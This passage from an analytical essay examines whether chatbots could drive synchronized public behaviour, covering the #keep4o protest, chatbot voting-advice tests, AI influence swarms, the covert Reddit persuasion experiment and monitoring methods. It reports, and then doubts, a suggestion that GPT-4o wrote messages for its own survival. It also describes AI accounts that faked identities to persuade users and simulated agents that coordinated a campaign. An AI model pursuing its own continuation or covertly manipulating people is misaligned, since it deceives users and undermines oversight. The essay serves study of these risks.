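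The same post contains some evidence that the choice of model matters. Mental health experts compared the models' answers in difficult conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions, pleas and farewells, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days. When it announced the model's final retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

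*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) was the first systematic study of the protest. It covered 1,482 English-language posts on X from only 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as grief for a lost friend, and 13% described relying on it for work. Posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not clearly more likely to express grief.

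Lai concludes that taking away people's choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, but the comparison only weakly supports it. Someone who complains about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right to choose, so the two kinds of language would tend to appear together anyway. The study also has no data on the many users who lost GPT-4o and posted nothing.

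The campaign revived whenever the model seemed under threat. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch emotional conversations to another model partway through, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A week later, Altman appeared on a live podcast, where a host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, according to Fortune (2026). Altman did not address the retirement directly but said relationships with chatbots were now more of a worry. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Some business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April, when OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT completely.

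Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting spiked when OpenAI first removed the model in August and was highest around the final retirement in February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it and 29% mentioned users' rights. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

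The campaigners were a small minority even among those who still used GPT-4o. If the 0.1% was a share of about 800 million people, about 800,000 people chose the model each day, more than 100 times the number of accounts Wu found. Other users may have protested elsewhere or signed petitions without posting.

AI wrote some of the protest messages. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" reported getting private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, many of them clearly written by GPT-4o. Lopez wonders whether the model had found a strategy for its own survival. A simpler explanation is that people who use an AI to write everything also use it to write complaints. Most users had lost access on 7 August, so the model could not have told them to start protesting that day. People have also mourned other chatbots. Many users of Replika, a companion app, were distraught when its maker scaled back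 its romantic features.

The campaign is still a case in which private conversations contributed to a burst of public action. Users had become attached to GPT-4o separately over many months, but this alone did not cause a burst. Then OpenAI removed the model for most of them at once. Like the ban on social media in Nepal, the removal was close to common knowledge. Users could see from the hashtag who else was angry, and OpenAI's quick reversal in August gave them reason to think that protesting again might work.

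Posting on X was easy and safe for these users, since it is free and doesn't depend on others joining in. Nobody had to persuade them at the time, because people who would miss the model only needed an occasion to say so. OpenAI might have softened the reaction by removing GPT-4o from different users on different days, but probably not by much, because in 2026 posts rose rapidly as soon as the company announced the retirement, two weeks before anyone lost access.

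## The same answers given to millions of people

The people who campaigned for GPT-4o had grown attached to it over many months. Ordinary advice could also lead people to make the same choice, without any attachment or attempt to persuade, if enough of them asked the same question, got the same answer and acted on it. Elections are a good place to look for this because millions of people have to choose between the same options by the same day.

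### The Dutch test of voting advice

About a week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority warned people not to ask chatbots which party to vote for. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat. For each party in parliament, the authority gave the chatbots 200 profiles of typical voters and asked for voting advice, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). It compared their advice with the results from StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established online questionnaires that show people which parties share their views.

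The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%, according to the press release *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The PVV got 30% of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA 25% (Dutch News, *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns*, 2025). The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party BBB first, even for profiles that matched those parties' positions exactly.

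An accurate adviser would have chosen the two favourites far less often. The parliament had 15 parties, according to torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning*, and each had the same number of profiles, so the two should have come first in about 13% of cases (2 out of 15).

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, thinks the chatbots oversimplified Dutch politics by placing each voter on the left or the right and then naming a party that seemed a safe choice for that side. This explanation fits the two favourites, which polls showed winning the most seats. It fits less well with how often the chatbots recommended JA21, a fairly new right-wing party with much less media coverage.

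The authority concluded that chatbots are unreliable as voting aids and that nobody outside the companies can check how they reach their answers. It asked the companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, and argued that any AI system that gives such advice should meet the European Union's strict rules for high-risk AI.

A similar test in Denmark suggests that the problem isn't limited to one country. In University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a team built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire. Chatbots recommended three parties far too often, and some models never ranked first Venstre, one of Denmark's traditional governing parties. So the favourites need not be the best-known parties, which would make them hard to predict without a test.

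### How many votes could this move?

Suppose 10% of Dutch voters ask a chatbot which party to choose, and 20% of those vote as it recommends. Then 2% of all voters would follow a chatbot's advice. The 10% and 20% are assumptions, because the authority tested chatbots and not voters.

Some of these people would have voted for one of the two favourites anyway. Even if the chatbots matched every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile correctly, they must have sent about half of the other parties' profiles to those two as well (43% of all cases, out of a possible 87%). The polls gave the two parties just over a third of the vote, so nearly two-thirds of real voters preferred someone else. If the chatbots redirected half of those, about a third of everyone who followed the advice would switch to one of the two favourites:

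**combined gain ≈ share who ask × share who comply × 1/3**

| Share who ask (assumed) | Share of those who comply (assumed) | Combined gain for the two parties |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10% | 50% | 1.7 percentage points |
| 30% | 50% | 5 percentage points |

The first row is worth about one seat in the 150-seat lower house, and two opposing parties would share it. The balance between left and right would hardly change, but smaller parties and those in the centre would lose votes.

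Even these numbers may be too high. People probably ignore advice to vote for a party they dislike, so they should be least likely to follow the chatbot when it is most wrong. D66, a centrist party that the chatbots had seldom put first, narrowly won the election. That makes a very large effect unlikely, though nobody could detect a one-point shift from the result.

### Voters and chatbots in the 2026 midterms

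In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 21% of US adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Far fewer seem to ask for a recommendation. Anthropic told NPR that people asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in late September, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). If a typical user had 20 conversations that week, about one user in 500 would have asked. That share probably rose as election day approached.

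NPR also tried to get voting advice from five chatbots by posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). All five declined at first. When NPR said the user was in a hurry, four gave the liberal and the conservative lists of candidates based on what each had said they cared about, but none gave the independent a list. *LLMs as voting advice machines*, another test of American voter profiles, found no case of a chatbot recommending a Republican to a Democrat or the reverse. The United States has only two main parties, which leaves much less room for the kind of mismatch that the Dutch authority found.

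Wrong answers about how to vote were more common. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports interim results from a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

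Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared these answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar. Neither this study nor NPR's test followed real voters, so they don't show whether anyone missed the election.

### Scattered and identical errors

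The damage a chatbot could do on a single day depends on more than its error rate. Suppose a million people ask for the date of an election, and each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 50,000 people will get a wrong date, give or take a few hundred. The wrong dates will differ, so some people will turn up early and learn of the mistake in time to vote.

Now suppose the chatbot gives everyone the same answer, which again has a 5% chance of being wrong. The average number of people misled is still 50,000, but 19 times out of 20 the chatbot misleads nobody, and 1 time in 20 it sends all one million people to vote on the same wrong day. This corresponds to a pairwise correlation of 1 in the variance formula. A test covering many elections would find a 5% error rate in both cases.

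Some of the midterm errors seem to have varied from answer to answer. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google AI gave inconsistent answers to common questions from voters. But chatbots that search the web can copy the same mistake from the same page. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. Of the guides that named a congressional district, 22% named the wrong one.

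The reporters traced some of these errors to small websites that AI had apparently helped to write. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district because it relied on a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". Another site, produced largely with AI tools, was among the chatbots' most-used sources, so an error there could reach users of several competing chatbots.

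Identical errors are at least easier to find and fix. If a chatbot told a million people the wrong date, election officials would probably hear about it within hours, and the company could correct the answer for everyone. After the Post contacted Amazon, for example, the company stopped its assistant Alexa from making voter guides. An identical error given only to people in one county might last much longer.

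### How alike are the answers?

An election has only one correct date, so accurate chatbots should all give it. Similar answers are more surprising when a question has many good ones. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 such questions to more than 70 AI models and collected 50 answers per question from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. A score of 1 means that two answers have essentially the same meaning. Random pairs of answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

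When a single model answered the same question 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

These scores exaggerate how often the models had the same idea, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so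 they were still more similar than pairs with different ideas, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of humans might also mention rivers often, but nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

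Neither study measured whether models recommend the same action. Two answers about a troubled bank could use almost identical words but give opposite advice, or share few words but both tell the user to withdraw their money. The important figure for synchronized behaviour is the share of answers that recommend the most common action, and the Dutch authority's 56% is closer to that than any similarity score.

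### ChatGPT's vocabulary in human speech

People seem to pick up some things from chatbots without meaning to. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; expanded in 2026) searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses more often than people do. The researchers identified these words by having OpenAI's models edit texts written by people and noting which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list.

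The researchers then transcribed 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes. To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, they combined data on other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed the same path before its release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than estimated (uncertainty range 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common, though the change was clear for only 15 of them.

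Several other explanations could produce such a rise:

- **Speakers may have read out scripts that ChatGPT wrote.** The researchers kept only episodes that a trained classifier judged to be unscripted. It was right about 90% of the time, so some scripted speech probably remained.
- **The words may already have been growing in popularity.** When the researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no comparable rise.
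- **The news may have changed what people talked about.** This explains the surge of "vaccine" in 2020, but "meticulous" and "boast" don't belong to any particular topic.
- **People may have learned the words from each other, or from articles written with ChatGPT.** The podcasts can't rule this out, because they don't show who had used a chatbot.

An experiment with 496 people shows that people can pick up words directly from an AI. Participants played a picture-guessing game with an AI that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, they described new pictures aloud with no AI present. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the AI's vocabulary.

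This is good evidence that a model used by millions can be a common driver of a small habit. But like the spread of tics, it is weak evidence about decisions. The change also built up over more than a year.

The use of "delve" fell after mid-2024 and ended up 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also used it much less. Other words, including "showcase" and "meticulous", stayed popular.

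### One edit to Grok's instructions

New habits of speech took months to build up, but a company can change its chatbot's answers to everyone within minutes. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball and the name of a streaming service.

xAI explained the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific Time. These instructions are a text that the model receives along with each user's question. The change told Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies. The company promised to publish the instructions, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

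The edit needed no retraining and no information about any user. People noticed it within hours because Grok's replies on X were public and plainly off the subject. A change that affected only relevant questions in private chats would be much harder to spot, like the hidden bias in the e-book experiment. People complained about Grok's replies, but there is no evidence that the replies changed anyone's behaviour in other ways.

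Companies make similar edits for good reasons. Anthropic updated Claude's default instructions before the midterms to improve its replies to people who wanted voting advice.

### Why people may still act differently

A chatbot's answer depends partly on how a person words the question, what they have told it before and which company's model they use. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, imagines French voters asking their chatbots on 18 April 2027, the day of the presidential election's first round, whom to vote for in light of their past conversations. They would all ask on the same day, but their different histories should lead to different answers.

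Personal context can also make like-minded people act together. Before the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, a liberal Democrat asked Claude how to help stop the Republican Spencer Pratt, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of another Democrat, Nithya Raman. Tactical voting works only if enough people choose the same candidate. If Claude gave the same advice to everyone who shared her aim, it would help them coordinate while giving other voters different answers.

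Many people also ignore what they are told. Badouard notes that sociologists have found since the 1950s that the media's influence on political opinions is limited and mostly indirect, and that family, friends and colleagues matter more.

The imaginary bank with a million customers shows how much these factors could matter together. Suppose that 10% of the customers ask a chatbot one morning whether to withdraw their money, and 20% of those do what it recommends (again, both are assumptions):

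| What the chatbots recommend | Extra withdrawals that day |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses one model, and it tells them all to withdraw | 20,000 |
| Customers are split evenly among three models, and only one recommends withdrawing | about 6,700 |
| That model also tells half of its users that insurance covers their savings | about 3,300 |

Even the smallest of these figures would stand out against the usual 10,000 withdrawals a day, but the bank could probably pay out that much easily.

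The second row applies only if the three models give their advice independently. But all three could give the same advice in response to the same news report. Having three competing models would then offer little protection, and withdrawals could rise to nearly the level in the first row.

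## Coordinated fake accounts run by AI agents

Even if a chatbot gave every customer of a bank the same advice, none of them could see whether the others were following it. Fake accounts on social media could make it look as if many people were already acting on it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents could run such accounts in large numbers. Experiments give the idea some support, but in the best-documented operations so far, people were still in charge and used AI as a tool.

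### What an AI swarm is

Schroeder and colleagues define an AI swarm by five features. Its accounts keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's responses in real time. They also need very little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule, so they looked much less like a crowd of separate people.

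Real campaigns may have only some of these features. For example, a campaign might use AI to write its posts while people still choose the strategy. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) therefore recommends treating the features as matters of degree.

The main danger is a false impression of agreement, according to *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary from the Max Planck Society, where Cha works. A view that many people hold deserves more weight if they reached it independently. But if 1,000 accounts recommend leaving a bank and one operator runs 990 of them, a reader has at most 11 independent sources.

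Schroeder and colleagues separate what has already happened from what they expect:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| AI models have changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Documented |
| Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States | Documented |
| A pro-Kremlin network publishes articles mainly for the software that collects AI training data | Likely, from analysis of its websites |
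| One operator could run thousands of AI personas | Projection |
| False agreement could shift opinions and norms | Projection |
| Swarms could mobilize voters, keep them at home or speed up antidemocratic action | Projection |

They call the projected harms "conditional claims", which depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding coordinated messages. The projection about mobilization matters most for synchronized behaviour, and they support it mainly with research on how people influence one another, not with cases of swarms mobilizing people.

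The pro-Kremlin network might also reach people indirectly, through AI models. If models learned from its articles, they might repeat the same claims to millions of users in private. The fake publications would then act as a common driver, even if hardly anyone read them directly.

### How false support could start a burst

In the second of Granovetter's crowds, nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with a single rioter. Suppose the other 99 people wrongly believed that a second person had joined. The two people with thresholds of 2 would then join, followed by everyone else in turn. In a real square, people could see that there was only one rioter. Online, they would find it much harder to check whether posts promising to attend a protest, or saying the writer had just withdrawn all their savings, came from real people.

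Public posts also come closer than private advice to creating common knowledge. A chatbot might persuade someone that their bank is unsafe, and fake accounts could then persuade them that other customers are leaving.

However, support from strangers may not influence people much. The Hong Kong experiment suggests that a swarm that exaggerated the size of a protest might even reduce attendance. Facebook's voting message had a detectable effect on turnout only when it showed friends' faces, so an account with a lasting identity might have more influence if it befriended people over several months, though it would reach fewer of them.

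### Does agreement between AI agents persuade people?

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested whether people are easier to persuade after watching an AI accept the same argument. The study divided 480 people in Japan equally among four conditions. In each, an AI tried to persuade the participant to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of them, a second AI called Yuu joined the conversation and at first expressed doubts. Yuu either accepted the argument in the third of five turns or never did. Some participants had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

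The researchers measured the change in attitude on a five-point scale. Setting the condition with the least change to zero gives the following comparison:

| Second AI | Extra change in attitude (points) |
|---|---|
| Accepts the argument, after a friendly chat | 0.63 |
| No second AI | 0.36 |
| Accepts the argument, without a chat | 0.20 |
| Never accepts it, after a friendly chat | 0 |

People were more easily persuaded when Yuu, the second AI, accepted the argument than when it held out. But even with the friendly chat, an accepting Yuu was not clearly better than no second AI, since the 0.27-point difference could have been chance. One visible sceptic more clearly made persuasion harder. An operator trying to create false agreement may therefore have trouble whenever real people openly disagree.

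Participants' acceptance rose sharply in the turn when Yuu gave in. This looks like conformity, but part of the rise may have been a recovery from Yuu's early doubts, because participants who heard them had started out less convinced than those with no second AI.

The friendly chat made a bigger difference, adding 0.43 points among participants who saw Yuu accept the argument. This supports the idea that fake accounts would gain influence by building relationships first. However, the experiment measured how people said they would like to eat, not what they ate. It also introduced Yuu as a "dialogue agent", and an account that passed for a human might have had more influence.

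A group of AIs can be more persuasive than one, at least on factual questions. In Lee and Lee's (2026) *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, 127 people in the UK and the United States discussed questions with three AI agents. When all three agents disagreed with a participant from the start, opinions on factual questions changed faster and further than when only one agent disagreed. Opinions on questions about values changed less, and less consistently. But three opponents also offer more arguments than one, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from their agreement.

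Some participants became suspicious when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and then held their original view more firmly. Whether a swarm changes people's views or hardens them may therefore depend on whether its agents seem independent.

### A simulated influence campaign

AI agents can coordinate with very little instruction, at least in a simulation. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small social network with 50 AI-run accounts. Ten of them were operators with instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. The researchers compared three settings, running each one three times:

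| What the operators had | Share of their reposts that went to fellow operators | Reposts by ordinary users per operator post |
|---|---|---|
| A shared goal only | 82% | 0.75 |
| A shared goal and a list of teammates | 96% | 1.02 |
| The same, plus regular votes on strategy | 94% | 1.19 |

The operators promoted one another about as much when they knew only who their teammates were as when they voted on strategy. This suggests that a swarm would not need a detailed plan or constant direction from a person.

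The simulation shows much less about how people would respond. The "ordinary users" were copies of the same language model as the operators, with profiles based on real Twitter users. They had no jobs, friends or savings, and using a hashtag had no consequences for them. A fifth of all accounts belonged to the campaign, a far larger share than an operator could expect on a major platform. The extra reposts also didn't come from a more varied audience. Orlando and colleagues note that users can use the hashtag without supporting the campaign.

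### The covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on users of Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI models wrote the replies. For some replies, other models first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts.

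The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users in April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the draft paper became unavailable to the public.

Users objected that they had not consented to the experiment or to the profiling, and that the forum banned undisclosed AI. The accounts had also posed as people with relevant jobs, such as trauma counsellors, or painful experiences. Facebook's experiment on emotional posts had raised similar concerns about consent, but it did not use fake people in whom users might confide. Some users also doubted the study's scientific value, since the researchers could not be sure that their accounts were arguing with humans.

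With Reddit's permission, the moderators released the AI's comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed all 1,532 of them, using an AI model to label the tactics:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with or correcting the user | 93% |
| Citing outside sources, such as laws or research | 75% |
| Appealing to supposed personal experience | 65% |
| Referring to a social identity, such as the user's age or politics | 46% |
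| Claiming an identity of its own | 43% |

Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human comments made no claim to authority, while nearly all of the AI's comments did. But Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the AI's comments with human replies in the same discussions. Their category of social identity was also so broad that it could include a passing reference to "teenagers" or "American tourists".

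This analysis describes the accounts' comments but doesn't measure how persuasive they were. Forum users can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and the AI accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 deltas each. They averaged about 46 comments each, so the awards were fairly frequent. Without a comparison with human commenters, these totals don't show that the AI was unusually persuasive, and a delta doesn't show that anyone acted differently.

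The experiment also didn't test the effect of false agreement among accounts. The 1,532 comments were spread across 1,515 discussions, so each user typically met one disguised AI, and the accounts almost never backed one another up.

### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

Before the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a company with close links to the Russian government, ran many Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from 1,496 American users to the posts in their feeds. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts.

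However, 1% of users accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, had roughly nine times as many of the agency's posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

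Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between these posts and changes in people's opinions, their sense of how divided the candidates were, or their votes. Their best estimate was a 0.18 percentage point reduction in Trump's vote, but the data would also fit anything from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, so the study makes a decisive effect unlikely but does not rule one out.

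Schroeder and colleagues cite this study as finding no detectable effect on turnout, but it did not measure turnout separately. It counted people who stayed at home only as part of a broader measure that also included switching candidates or voting for a third party. The study covered only Twitter and could not establish cause and effect.

*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) found that users behaved differently after the agency's accounts contacted them. This is weak evidence of influence, because people's behaviour on Twitter also changes as an election approaches.

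Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome some limits of the 2016 campaign, whose messages people had to write and test by hand. AI can produce more messages at lower cost, but that doesn't by itself solve the campaign's other problem, that most people saw few or none of its posts.

### Operations that AI companies have caught

Recent operations have had similar trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group that promoted a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute. The group used ChatGPT to write posts for X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram. Most of the posts got few views, although the group's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

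OpenAI grades such operations from one to six on the Breakout Scale, according to how far their messages spread. It put this operation at the lower end of Category Three, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people. OpenAI put another group, which it called "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One because the group posted on a single platform and showed no sign of spreading beyond its own accounts.

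An operation that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October 2026 spread much further. OpenAI named it "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Russian operatives ran a fake think tank in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there.

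Yet Dark Clark looked very little like an AI swarm. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and also to forge "leaked" documents. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the think tank hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published seems to have been their own research.

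The Iranian operation in the same report created seven fake Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Both operations reached an audience through credible-looking institutions and existing news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly concluded that, in an earlier case, the popularity of the accounts posting the material probably mattered more than the use of AI.

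A high grade on the Breakout Scale shows that a message spread, but not that people acted on it. The operators' own claims of success are also poor evidence, because people reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) concludes that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains in question.

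### Successful operations may go unseen

The operations that companies catch may be the clumsier ones. Suppose investigators find half of all failed operations but only a tenth of successful ones. If they found 19 failures and one success, the true totals would be about 38 and 10, a success rate of 21% rather than the 5% among the known cases. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the known cases can't show how often such operations succeed.

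AI companies also mainly see what happens on their own services, so they have no chat records to examine when an operator runs a freely downloadable model on private computers. The study of the 2016 election was similarly limited, because it could count only accounts that investigators had already identified.

Past cases may also understate what newer models can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of its influence cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable classes of model. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones, so the public record includes more than trivial failures.

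These objections are stronger for slow changes in opinion than for bursts of action. A hidden campaign could slightly reduce people's trust in their banks over several years without anyone noticing, but if it caused a bank run, everyone would notice the run and regulators would look for the cause. The lack of any known case is therefore reasonable evidence that AI swarms have not often caused large bursts on their own. It is much weaker evidence that they have never contributed to one, because a few fake accounts could encourage the first people to act and then be hard to find among the thousands of real people who followed.

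## What monitoring would detect

If a chatbot led thousands of people to act on the same day, organisations that rarely share data would each hold part of the evidence. A bank can see who withdrew money without knowing whose advice they took, while an AI company knows what its chatbot advised but usually not what anyone did next. Social media platforms see public posts, and outside researchers see only how a chatbot answers their own test questions.

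### Counting what people do

Public health agencies look for outbreaks by counting cases, and the same method works for bank withdrawals or calls to a politician's office. The agency first estimates how many cases to expect that day, given the season, the day of the week and any holidays. It then sets an alarm limit, often two or three standard deviations above this baseline, and investigates when a count exceeds the limit.

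How large a burst must be to set off the alarm depends on how much the count normally varies. The imaginary bank with a million customers expects 10,000 withdrawals a day. If customers decided independently, the standard deviation would be about 100, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at 300 extra withdrawals. But with a pairwise correlation of only 0.001, the variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 3,150. It would then take about 9,450 extra withdrawals, nearly double the usual number, to set off the alarm. An effect as large as that of Facebook's voting message would add 3,900 withdrawals, too few to set it off.

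The alarm would be more sensitive if the baseline accounted for predictable causes of some of the variation, such as paydays and tax deadlines. If the bank could predict three-quarters of the variance, the remaining standard deviation would be half as large, and about 4,700 extra withdrawals would set off the alarm. The bank could instead lower the limit, but it would then get more false alarms. If daily counts follow a bell curve, a limit of three standard deviations gives a false alarm about once every two years, while a limit of two gives one about every six weeks. A regulator watching 1,000 banks would get more than one false alarm a day even with a limit of three standard deviations.

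A burst can also be small nationally but large in one place. If the bank's 10,000 withdrawals normally come equally from 100 towns, an extra 80 in one town would nearly double that town's count and barely change the total. Analysts look for such clusters with a scan statistic. They move a window across the map and the calendar, trying many sizes, and find the window whose count most exceeds its baseline. Some of the thousands of windows will look unusual by chance, so the analysts also simulate many sets of data with no real cluster, note the most extreme window in each, and raise an alarm only if the one from the real data is more extreme than, say, 99% of those. A window could also be an age group, or the users of one chatbot if the bank knew who they were.

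This kind of monitoring easily misses slow changes, because a baseline calculated from recent weeks rises along with the behaviour. It also easily misses small increases in behaviour that is already widespread. Facebook's message probably added only about 0.4% to turnout in 2010, and no count of voters would have revealed it. An alarm based on daily totals would also have come too late for Silicon Valley Bank, which ran out of cash within a day.

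The main weakness of counts is that they don't show why people acted. The withdrawals from Silicon Valley Bank would have set off the same alarm whether customers were reacting to the bank's announcement, to Twitter or to a chatbot. Still, banks, hospitals and election offices already have the data, and daily totals raise few privacy concerns. Counts over shorter periods raise more, since eight girls in a cluster at one school may be identifiable.

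### Holding some users back from an update

An AI company can test whether a new model changes users' behaviour by keeping a randomly chosen holdout group off it. News stories and paydays affect both groups alike. If users with the new model start to withdraw more money than the holdout group, and the difference is too large to be chance, the new model must be the cause.

This comparison can reveal effects that would be lost in the total. Suppose a new model raises the share of customers who withdraw money on a given day from 1.0% to 1.1%. At the imaginary bank, that means 1,000 extra withdrawals, about a ninth of what the alarm needs. But a bad news day, which makes the total so variable, raises withdrawals in both groups and largely cancels out. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

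**n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²**

where p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. With p = 1.05% and δ = 0.1 percentage points, n is about 166,000. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (statisticians call this 80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Smaller effects need far more users, because δ is squared:

| Rise to detect | Users needed in each group |
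|---|---|
| From 1.0% to 2.0% | about 2,400 |
| From 1.0% to 1.1% | about 166,000 |
| From 1.0% to 1.01% | about 16 million |

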